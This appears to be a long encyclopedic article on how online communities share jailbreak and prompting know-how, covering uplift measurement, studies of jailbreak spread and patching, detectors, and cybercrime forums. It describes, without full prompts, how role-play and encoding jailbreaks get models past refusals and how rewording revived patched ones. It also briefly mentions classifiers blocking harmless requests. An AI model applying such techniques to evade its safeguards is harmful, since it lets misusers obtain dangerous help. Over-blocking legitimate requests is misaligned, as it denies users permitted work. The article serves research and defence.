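# Misuse uplift from user communities that share prompting know-how

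## What uplift, elicitation and prompting know-how mean

Misuse uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The concern is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text or code in reply to a written request called a prompt. A model that helps a student understand a virus, or a programmer find a flaw in software, may help someone with worse intentions do the same. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, and some also run studies to measure how much a would-be attacker could gain from a model.

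Participants in those studies usually work alone. Outside the laboratory, users of AI models share prompts that worked, compare models, sell ready-made tools and teach newcomers, and people who want harmful output do the same. Someone who starts from the results of many earlier attempts may get more out of the same model than someone who starts from nothing. It is hard to ask how much more without first defining some terms, because researchers use several of them in conflicting ways.

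### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a task above a stated baseline. The baseline is what the same person could do without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes an uplift study as comparing people's performance with the model to their performance at the baseline, with the difference being the model's marginal contribution.

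*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several other uses of "uplift". The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main term because it presupposes a gain, when a model can also leave people no better off, or worse off. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 16 researchers who run such experiments, calls the term a misnomer for the same reason. The objection is reasonable, but the term is already established, and uplift can be negative.

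"Baseline" causes more trouble in practice, because some researchers use it for a measurement of the same people before they got the model and others for a separate control group. The guidelines warn that the earlier measurement cannot replace a control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group with internet access may unintentionally receive some of the treatment. The right measure also depends on who might misuse the model, and a well-funded group would need a different test from a low-skilled lone actor with few resources. For the lone actor, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that the test might be whether they can finish a protocol with poor materials and no new equipment.

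*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, measures uplift against a baseline of publicly available research and tools, including community forums. It makes sense to include forum advice about the task itself in the baseline, because people could read it whether or not the model existed. But forum advice about how to prompt a model is useless to anyone without a model, so it cannot raise the baseline, and whatever it adds counts as part of the uplift.

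### Difference and ratio

A researcher who has success rates with and without the model can subtract one from the other or divide one by the other. The invented numbers below show how much the two results can differ.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

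The model looks far more dangerous on the hard task if uplift is measured as a ratio, but more dangerous on the easier task if it is measured as a difference. If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would produce 40 extra successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one. The two measures also give different pictures in real data on harmless work. *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance jobs, measured how much the agents improved when a human expert gave feedback. The gains ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points, but from 29% to 71% as a proportion of each agent's starting score.

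*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the standard metric. It defines "harmful capability uplift" as the added ability to cause harm that a person gets from a model, beyond what conventional tools provide. The formula is U = HAI / H, the performance of human and AI together divided by the performance of the human alone. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a value of 5 means a fivefold improvement. The paper argues that because the ratio has no units, it allows comparison between tasks that researchers score differently. If the person alone has no chance of success, H is zero and U becomes infinite. The paper treats this case as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

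The ratio has weaknesses that matter for small studies. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so if 40% of people can do a task unaided, the ratio can't exceed 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect, but when U compares success rates, no task with a baseline above 20% could reach it. The ratio is infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, and this result is also unreliable in small groups. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and a rate of about 1% would be enough to make the flag false.

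Gupta and colleagues measure uplift as a difference. They call it material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, whether people use the model to write plans from scratch or to improve existing ones. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the easier task in the table would meet the size requirement and the hard one would not, whereas a ratio threshold of 5 would pass only the hard one. Both measures are valid, because the difference suits questions about how many more attacks would succeed, and the ratio shows how much more achievable a model has made a task that used to be nearly out of reach. Publishing both success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

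Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third measurement, the performance of the AI alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person alone succeeds 10% of the time, the model alone 30%, and the two together 25%. The uplift ratio is 2.5, a large gain for the person. But the pair does worse than the model alone, so the "synergy ratio", which divides the joint result by the better of the two separate results, is only about 0.83. This person is using the model badly, and better advice on how to use it could raise the joint result without any change to the model.

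### Safeguards, jailbreaks and elicitation

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also monitor usage and ban accounts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, sorts the measures for deployed models into those that act on the model and those that act on access to it. Developers commonly combine several measures. When the tests by Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon added training examples aimed at that weakness and updated the content moderation around the model.

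A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the hazard, which is the kind of harm a request concerns, from the attack, which is the technique used to disguise or transform the request. Role-play and encoding are two broad classes of attack. The benchmark gives the model a harmful request first plainly and then in transformed form, and records whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Jailbreaks spread easily between people with different aims because an attack that does not depend on the particular hazard can be reused for another. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

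Elicitation is the broader activity of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools or repeated attempts. It matters even when the model refuses nothing, because a capable model can answer a clumsy request poorly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only one test configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the result. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain tasks for AI agents, the elicitation method made a much larger difference than the model version.

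Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for an elicitation effort comparable to what a motivated bad actor would put in, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so the right amount remains an open question. The standard is also ambiguous about how many people are involved. An actor working alone may have only their spare time, but under collective elicitation, where many people share what works and build on each other's results, the comparable effort is that of the whole group.

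### The four parts of prompting know-how

Prompting know-how is knowing how to get the output you want from a model. It has four parts, and a person may have some without the others.

Getting past refusals is the most conspicuous part of prompting know-how. It means knowing which jailbreaks currently work on which model. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Jailbreaks are useless on a model that doesn't refuse, but the rest of the know-how still helps.

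Getting accurate and usable answers is a separate skill, and research on harmless tasks provides good experimental evidence for it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image model. They randomly assigned each person either DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model came closer to the target. When the researchers ran the prompts written for the old model on the new one, they got only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to what the new model could do.

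The same paper offers a simple mathematical model of when and why user skill matters. Output quality is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompts. A user who chooses x to maximize Q − kx, where k is the burden of each unit of effort, reaches a quality of 1 − k/(θs). If k = 0.05, then with a weak model (θ = 0.2), a user of skill 0.5 reaches 0.50 and a user of skill 1 reaches 0.75. With a strong model (θ = 0.8), they reach 0.88 and 0.94. The gap shrinks as models improve, so prompting know-how may come to matter less for quality. But the formula has no term for refusals, and a stronger model with stronger safeguards could leave a wide gap between people who can get past them and people who cannot.

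Knowing which model suits which task saves a lot of wasted effort. A single model can be much better in one field than another. Raters found that the model Gupta and colleagues tested gave expert-level instruction in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones. Models also differ in what they refuse and what they are good at, and an experienced user knows roughly how.

A user also has to judge whether an answer is right. In the image experiment this took no expertise, since the target picture was shown next to the result. Someone attempting an unfamiliar laboratory procedure has no such reference. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a theoretical study of skill and AI assistance, treats the ability to verify answers as a separate variable that rises with a person's skill at the work. At zero skill, the person does no better than random guessing. This is an assumption that the study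 did not measure, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a beginner with an excellent jailbreak may still be unable to tell a working answer from a mistake stated confidently.

Judging answers therefore overlaps with knowledge of the task, which is otherwise separate from prompting know-how. A chemist who has never used a chatbot has plenty of task knowledge but no prompting know-how. Prompting know-how includes only the general part of judging, such as a sense of the kinds of mistakes models tend to make.

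Know-how is also distinct from access, which consists of accounts, payment and permission to use a model. A ban removes access but not what the user has learned. Someone who holds a model's parameters can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. A person who downloads the result gains a different tool rather than more know-how. Changes by the developer can suddenly make existing know-how useless. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw the same model begin to refuse far more often while the team was preparing a study.

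### What can be written down and what takes practice

Some know-how is short enough to fit in a message, such as a jailbreak (a piece of text or a short recipe) or a list of what each model is good at. Anyone can copy it without understanding it. It also becomes outdated. Jahani and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that did well on one model version did worse, or failed entirely, on the next.

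Other know-how comes only with use. *The AI Pyramid* (2026), a conceptual paper on workforce skills, compares the gap between knowing about AI and working fluently with it to the gap between studying a foreign language and speaking it like a native. One expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. In the image experiment, people improved by trial and error, and having a language model automatically rewrite their prompts removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. This is some evidence that general prompting expertise does not transfer well through an automatic tool, but it is limited because the rewriting program did not know which picture the user wanted, whereas someone on a forum can ask.

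People can also practice together. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, found that members developed their understanding of AI tools through discussions that increased around events such as the release of a new model. Early discussions were about access and setup, and later ones were about the tools' limits. Community members can thus help each other learn faster what no document contains, by answering questions and looking at each other's failures. Unlike copying a text, this coaching takes the teacher's time.

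### Community-level uplift and two hard cases

Community-level uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have both the model and a community's shared know-how, compared with the same people without the model. Suppose 10% of them succeed without the model, 20% with the model but no advice, and 35% with the model and the community's know-how. The community-level uplift is 25 percentage points, while a single-user trial, in which participants work alone and may not exchange advice, would measure an uplift of 10 points. Community-level uplift could also be lower than single-user uplift, for instance if the community mostly circulates tricks that no longer work.

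Someone who buys a ready-made service can type a plain question and get an answer that the model would otherwise have refused to give, because the service does all the prompting. The buyer learns nothing and would return to the baseline if the service closed. This still seems to be community-level uplift, because what somebody else learned about prompting has raised the buyer's chance of success. In the definition, "having" the know-how must therefore mean having the use of it. But part of the gain comes from the change to the model if the seller runs a modified open-weight model, and part comes from access if the seller mainly provides accounts that the buyer could not open. The buyer may also remain unable to judge the answers.

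In the other case, a trained colleague puts a person's questions to the model. The colleague's skill counts as shared know-how for the same reason as the seller's, but the colleague also knows about the task and can catch mistakes, and so would have been useful without a model. The uplift should therefore be measured against the same two people working without a model, and the design used by Vaccaro and colleagues allows for this by comparing a group with AI to a group working alone. Suppose the person succeeds 10% of the time alone, 25% with the colleague and no model, and 40% with both. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but comparing with the person alone would give 30. Finding out how much of the 15 comes from the colleague's training would require testing another pair with the model, in which the colleague is equally knowledgeable but hasn't been taught to use it.

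## How public communities build up and pass on prompting techniques

Users began posting jailbreaks on public forums soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that 7,308 accounts had shared from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, mainly Reddit forums, Discord servers, and prompt-sharing websites. Based on users' tags, 1,405 of the prompts were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts.

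These figures are out of date because the study tested GPT-3.5 and models of the same generation, and developers have since replaced both the models and their safeguards. The sequence of events is probably less dated. Someone finds a technique, others try it, and users favour some versions over others through votes and comments. Users then edit those versions and copy them elsewhere, and eventually the developer blocks them.

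### Finding a technique and trying it out

Of the 803 accounts, 632 posted only one jailbreak, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that amateurs do most of the sharing. Nobody vouches for such a prompt, but the comments under it often discuss whether it works, which provides a rough form of testing. The person who posted the prompt may have tried it on one request, while readers try it on many others.

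Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts whose users had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and had shared nine each on average. These were 3% of the accounts and, if none of the prompts overlap, they shared about 18% of the jailbreaks. The user of the most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. That user also discussed strategy and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to prompts for GPT-4 and Google's Bard, work that takes know-how gained through practice.

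These people's aims are harder to establish. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues searched the same collection for clean examples of universal jailbreaks. They started with 2,674 distinct prompts, although Shen and colleagues report only 1,405. They discarded 1,036 as long role-play stories that were meant to produce explicit content and couldn't be reused for another purpose. After sorting the rest, they had 938 universal jailbreaks, about a third of the starting set. Much of what users tagged as a jailbreak was thus of little use to an attacker. Readers can't infer an author's aims even from a universal jailbreak, because a bored teenager, a security researcher and a fraudster could all use the same text.

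### Selection by votes

One website, no longer maintained, let users vote jailbreaks up or down and listed the most popular first. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could fall in the ranking. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from 2023, with vote counts for 76 single-message universal jailbreaks, and used them to model how two kinds of people choose jailbreaks.

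In this model, a novice wants a jailbreak that works and is most likely to find one that is already well known, so the novice's chance of picking a given jailbreak is proportional to its net votes, v. An experienced user follows the latest discussion, so that user's chance of picking it is proportional to dv/dt, the rate at which it is gaining votes. A jailbreak is never picked if the relevant value is zero or negative.

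As an invented example, suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks. The older one has 900 net votes and gains 2 a day, while the newer one has 100 and gains 18 a day. A novice picks the older one 90% of the time, and an experienced user picks the newer one 90% of the time. If the developer has just blocked the older one, most novices will fail on their first attempt and most experienced users will not notice the change.

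Piet and colleagues simulated novice and experienced users choosing jailbreaks. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day of the ten-month period and assumed an even chance that a novice or an experienced user was choosing. They dated each jailbreak's arrival from the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the early period when only close followers knew about it. An experienced user's advantage should be largest in that period.

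Tests by Shen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak's popularity is a limited guide to how well it works. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups of related jailbreaks and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred GPT-3.5 from answering. The model answered 41% of the questions when asked plainly, 68.5% with these widely copied jailbreaks, and 64.4% with 129 jailbreaks from smaller groups. A newcomer who took a well-known prompt therefore gained only about four percentage points on average over one who took an obscure prompt. However, more of the well-known prompts were highly effective, with 27% working more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the obscure ones.

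The averages combine very different results across subjects. On questions about illegal activity, the widely copied jailbreaks raised the share of questions the model answered from 5% to 52%, and the best of them got an answer every time. On political lobbying, where the model already answered 97% of questions, they lowered the share to 90% because some of the prompts gave the model a role unrelated to the question.

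### Editing and families of prompts

Users rarely write jailbreaks from scratch. To trace who had built on what, Shen and colleagues compared every jailbreak with every other, nearly a million pairs, by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Planet" becomes "plant" with one deletion but needs four changes to become "comet". A common way to turn the distance into a similarity is to divide it by the length of the longer word and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.83 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

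The researchers linked any two prompts whose similarity was above 0.5. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into groups with more internal links than chance would produce. This yielded 131 groups of related prompts, which the paper calls "communities", though they consist of texts, not people.

The method groups prompts by shared wording, so the 131 groups are not a count of techniques. It would separate two prompts that express the same idea in different words, and it would keep a long prompt in the same group after a user added a new trick to it.

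About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. In these smaller groups, an average of two accounts shared the prompts on two sources over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and modify a jailbreak once it has proved effective, and that the others soon disappear. But widely copied and obscure prompts differed only modestly in effectiveness in their own tests, which suggests that early attention also strongly influenced which prompts spread.

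Editing made the prompts longer. The earliest large group averaged 426 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the group that attracted the most attention after it, which combined several classes of attack, averaged 934. Average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released updated models. Among the 55 widely copied prompts in the test, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Users may have added material without knowing which parts mattered. Alternatively, the extra length may have helped against the updated models, which the test could not detect because it used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

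### Copying to other platforms and other models

Techniques usually started on Reddit or Discord. The first jailbreak in the earliest large group appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Techniques usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, which is a long time if a developer is already working on a fix.

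That order had begun to change by the end of the study. Discord and Reddit supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in every month up to August 2023, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the newest large groups appeared on only one website and never on a forum. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to sites that let users package a jailbreak together with a model, so visitors don't need to copy the prompt. Paid services offer the same convenience.

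In 2023, a person who had learned a jailbreaking technique for the most popular chatbot could often use it on others. On the website that asked users to name their target model, about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, but many also worked on other models. The most effective ones got answers to 91% of the forbidden questions from Google's PaLM 2 and 97% from ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

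### Patches and outdated detectors

Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three successive versions of GPT-3.5 and measured the percentage of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Asked plainly | Widely copied jailbreaks: average | Widely copied: best | Obscure jailbreaks: average | Obscure: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
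| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June update made almost no difference. In November most of the jailbreaks stopped working. By then, the model answered 42% of the questions when asked plainly but only 10% when a typical, widely copied jailbreak was added. It also refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard, and the refusal to add 1 and 1 suggests that the safeguard reacted to the jailbreak rather than to the harmful request.

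Obscure jailbreaks survived better than widely copied ones. Three of them, two from Discord and one from a website, still worked more than 80% of the time. This is probably because developers read the same forums as everyone else and deal with popular techniques first. If so, votes guide newcomers towards techniques that are about to fail. The block was also easy to weaken, as automatic rewording brought the success rate of the best of the widely copied prompts from 48% back up to as much as 86%. A community that notices a patch can therefore repair some of its old prompts instead of starting again.

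Detectors that scan prompts for jailbreaks face the same turnover. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained the detector every week on its own classifications of the latest prompts, without new human labels. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one, with the false alarm rate held at one harmless prompt in a thousand.

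Weekly retraining worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones, as one would expect if users edit each other's texts. But the data probably make jailbreaks appear to change more slowly than they did. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from the 76 on the voting site, combined with different harmful requests. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it, whereas forum members report failures to each other within hours or days of a change.

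The retrained detector did worse on unfamiliar attacks. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others in turn and checks whether a model answers them. This tests the prompt's effect rather than its wording, so the method does not need earlier examples of the technique.

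### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors communities automatically. From January to May 2025, it checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter/X and security forums every hour. It selected posts using a list of 127 terms, then used a language model to judge whether each post described a real weakness. This produced 352 candidates. The researchers could process 312 of them, and 198 remained after they removed near-duplicates. The paper also mentions 2,800 unique vulnerabilities that qualified for assessment, but does not explain how that number relates to the 198.

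The researchers tested each prompt on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table lists their results alongside the places where Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks two years earlier.

| Where found | Share of 1,405 jailbreaks, 2023 | Share of 198 prompts, 2025 | Success rate in the 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 33% | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 30% | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 36% | not searched | – |
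| GitHub | not searched | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | not searched | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Discord's share seems to have grown, but the 2025 study did not search the websites that had been the largest source in 2023. Between Discord and Reddit alone, Discord had 52% in 2023 and 58% in 2025, and a different choice of servers could explain the increase. Gasmi and colleagues describe the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but their data are a single snapshot, so they show where the system found a prompt, not where it was invented. The paper's diagram of a technique spreading from one platform to the next is hypothetical.

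The success rates are even harder to compare. Part of the drop from an average of 69% in early 2023 to 2% in 2025 surely reflects better safeguards, because the models were newer and better defended. But the 2025 rate does not describe the prompts as users posted them. The researchers put each one through 71 automatic rewrites, from translation to encoding, and counted every version. A prompt that succeeded in one version and failed in the other 70 would score 1.4%, although its user needs only the version that works. They also put 45% of all replies in a middle category for partial or ambiguous answers, while Shen and colleagues recorded only whether the model had answered the question. What is counted matters even within the 2025 paper, which also reports success rates of 11% for lower-risk prompts and 17% for higher-risk prompts in a set of 22,152 tests.

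Comparisons within the 2025 study are more reliable. Prompts from Discord worked 3.9% of the time on Anthropic's Claude models and 1.6% on OpenAI's, while prompts from GitHub worked 0.9% of the time on Claude and 1.8% on OpenAI's models. Discord users favoured psychological manipulation and GitHub users favoured technical disguises, and the two model families had different weaknesses. All these differences are small. Only 17% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one model family, so knowing which technique suits which model may now be a more valuable part of the know-how than in 2023.

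0DIN, a company that offers a tool for testing models against known attacks, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The drop to 11 probably overstates the progress, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June, before 0DIN had finished testing. The decline still fits the lower success rates of 2025, with most of a community's old jailbreaks failing on a new model and a few still working.

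Neither the older nor the newer figures show whether anyone came to harm. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it addressed the forbidden question specifically, and did not test whether its instructions would work. Most of the evidence also concerns what people post, which may differ from what they use. Piet and colleagues provide rare evidence of use. They took about 19,700 prompts from a public log of real chatbot conversations to serve as harmless examples, and found 54 jailbreaks among them, about 1 in 365. They inspected only the prompts that drew a toxic reply from a test model, so they may have missed some. This shows that people use jailbreaks, but finding out what they did after the chat would require police records, victim reports or interviews.

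### Secrecy and publication

If popular techniques get blocked first, a group that has found a good one has a reason to keep it secret. One of the large groups in the 2023 data began on Discord, and its prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, compared with the usual lag of about three weeks. Shen and colleagues found comments in which members explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

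When a group keeps a technique secret, fewer people test and improve it. Secrecy also distorts the research. The 2023 study could measure this delay only because the researchers had joined the server and the prompts eventually leaked. A technique that never left a private channel would be missing from the data and would not affect the average lag. Gasmi and colleagues found no prompt that scored above 47 on their 100-point risk scale, and they suppose that the more dangerous ones stay private. They may be right, but a third of the score came from how widely a community had adopted the prompt, so a secret prompt would have scored low anyway.

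Some people withhold a technique to keep it from attackers. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a universal jailbreak that its author came across while working on ways to monitor AI systems for hidden aims. The post describes the jailbreak only in general terms and omits the prompt. The author worried that even this outline might let someone reconstruct the attack, and cited disclosure to developers as one reason for publishing it anyway. Withholding the prompt may delay attackers less than it seems to, since the jailbreak combined techniques that others had already published.

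Publishing a technique in full can have consequences far beyond the forum. SecurityWeek reported that Fable 5's safeguards passed requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published a jailbreak for it. On 12 June the US government imposed an export ban on the model, and Anthropic switched it off.

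Accounts differ on what caused the ban. 0DIN attributes it to the attention that Pliny's jailbreak attracted. Techzine reports that the government acted on a tip, reportedly from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about a jailbreak that Anthropic called "limited". The tip may have concerned the published jailbreak or another one. The model returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted its restrictions. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the weakness had been addressed by then.

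Publication in this case led to a fix within three weeks, but everyone who used the model lost access to it. Publication also drew attention to one technique when 0DIN already knew of 11 that worked. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but it had chosen a wide safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and its classifiers still block some harmless requests from ordinary users.

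## Shared know-how in criminal forums and armed groups

People who post jailbreaks on Reddit or Discord rarely say what they want them for. The purpose is usually clearer on cybercrime forums and in armed groups, so research there comes closer to showing whether shared prompting know-how helps people do harm. Two studies of cybercrime forums, both with data from before 2026, found a lot of talk about AI but few members who gained much from it. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, by contrast, described visiting trainers, specialist units and a procedure for getting questions answered. Other people skip the learning and pay for a service that someone else has set up.

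### What forum members teach each other

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums, with 2,264 messages posted by 1,661 contributors. The conversations dated from January to July 2025. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a company that collects posts from both beginners' forums and forums that admit only vetted members. They used its AI search tool to find 12,707 threads on AI and its malicious uses. They excluded threads about sexual images or automated cryptocurrency trading, bare lists of AI tools and anything irrelevant, then coded the rest by hand. The table shows how often the main subjects came up.

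| Subject | Share of all coded subjects |
|---|---|
| Criminal AI products and how well they perform | 16.4% |
| Jailbreaking mainstream models | 12.8% |
| Using mainstream models for crime | 8.8% |
| Scepticism about AI's value | 8.8% |
| AI-written posts lowering the quality of the forum | 4.8% |
| Offers to build custom AI tools | 4.0% |
| Fear that using AI will expose the user | 3.2% |
| Stolen or fraudulently obtained AI accounts | 2.8% |

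Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, covered a longer period with a much larger collection. They searched more than 100 million posts for terms related to AI and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. These were too many to read closely, so the researchers drew 300 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had identified. They added 2,603 threads that a language model had identified as being about coding with AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

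The 2,603 threads were longer and more detailed than the others, and Hughes and colleagues say that these threads alone would have given a wholly misleading picture. Other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples. The table above calls for similar caution, because Dupont and colleagues also found their conversations through an AI search, specifically for malicious uses. Their figures show what interested members discuss but can't show how many members are interested.

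Members who are interested teach each other. Most of the jailbreaking conversations that Dupont and colleagues read explained how to do it, some in general terms and others with complete prompts. Members compared models and tended to regard DeepSeek as compliant and Claude as difficult. They posted academic papers on new attacks and discussed whether criminals could use them. One person offered $120 an hour for advice on which model to use and help setting it up. One of the more exclusive forums opened an AI section in March 2025 after its members asked for one.

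The researchers rated 40% of the conversations as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, 28% as competent and 32% as expert. They rated whole conversations rather than people, so a conversation rated as expert may also have included beginners, as one would expect if the experts were teaching.

Some members also bring skills from other kinds of crime. Hughes and colleagues found several discussions that described jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. A fraudster who treats a chatbot as another target can apply years of experience to it.

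But what members taught each other was narrow, mostly jailbreaks and ways of making money from generated text and pictures, usually through fraud or low-paying online schemes. They hardly ever exchanged prompts for a particular technical step of a crime. Hughes and colleagues found no community built around prompts for writing malware, though they had thought one might form, as communities have around AI images and music. Of the four parts of prompting know-how, the forums were good at passing on ways past refusals and opinions about which model to use. They did much less to help members get accurate answers to technical questions, or recognise them.

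### Doubt, failure and low uptake

Even the jailbreaks became less useful. Hughes and colleagues describe early successes, then widespread frustration from late 2024, when working methods became hard to find and usually lasted from a few days to a week. Members turned to jailbreaks for models they could run on their own computers. Developers can't patch a model that someone has already downloaded, but the members found these models slower and much less capable. The researchers, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that safeguards were having a real effect, because even a safeguard that people can get around slows them down.

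The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used criminal AI tools to learn to hack or to build something that worked. Most forum members who reported benefits could already program, and many were describing their legal jobs or hobbies. They asked chatbots about error messages they would once have searched for on the web. Several warned that a person who doesn't understand code can't tell which part of it has broken, or even ask the model to fix it. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with the help of DeepSeek, another replied that this kind of opponent would give a threat analyst little work.

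Dupont and colleagues found similar complaints in the conversations they read. Members called AI-written code unreliable and said that good malware still required advanced knowledge. Many believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were passing information to the police, and advised each other to treat every chat as though an investigator were reading it. A few rejected AI completely. One sceptic admitted that they might be trying to protect their job.

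The volume of discussion was also modest. Hughes and colleagues identified 11 AI-related topics in their data and never found more than 100 threads a month within them. Their method may have missed some relevant threads, since it failed to assign any topic to 44% of the threads in a set of forum sections devoted to AI. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, with a small core of innovators trying things out.

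Part of the explanation is that beginners in cybercrime already had plenty of help. Most cybercrime uses scripts, templates and stolen data that other people have prepared, and newcomers can buy these or get older ones for free. For simple attacks, a chatbot therefore provides uplift only if it works better than a ready-made script. Hughes and colleagues add a social reason. Newcomers come to the forums partly for company and a sense of belonging, and many dislike the idea of learning from a machine. Members complained bitterly about posts that a chatbot had obviously written.

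AI did catch on in low-profit schemes that depended on volume. Members used it to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, to write e-books and to keep up conversations in romance scams. These businesses had been automated for years and could easily use a tool that produced passable text, although someone still had to edit the results and avoid detection. Dupont and colleagues also cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, that AI tools make online scams considerably larger and more profitable. AI can therefore do substantial harm through fraud even if few people who want to write malware use it.

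The lack of success stories is harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were bringing large gains, members would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they do with everything else that works. This is reasonable, but the researchers also suggest that members stopped discussing automated article-writing, after an early peak, because it had begun to work well. In that case there was at least a burst of discussion first. Still, a quiet forum could mean that a technique has failed, that it has become routine, or that the people who profit from it are keeping it to themselves.

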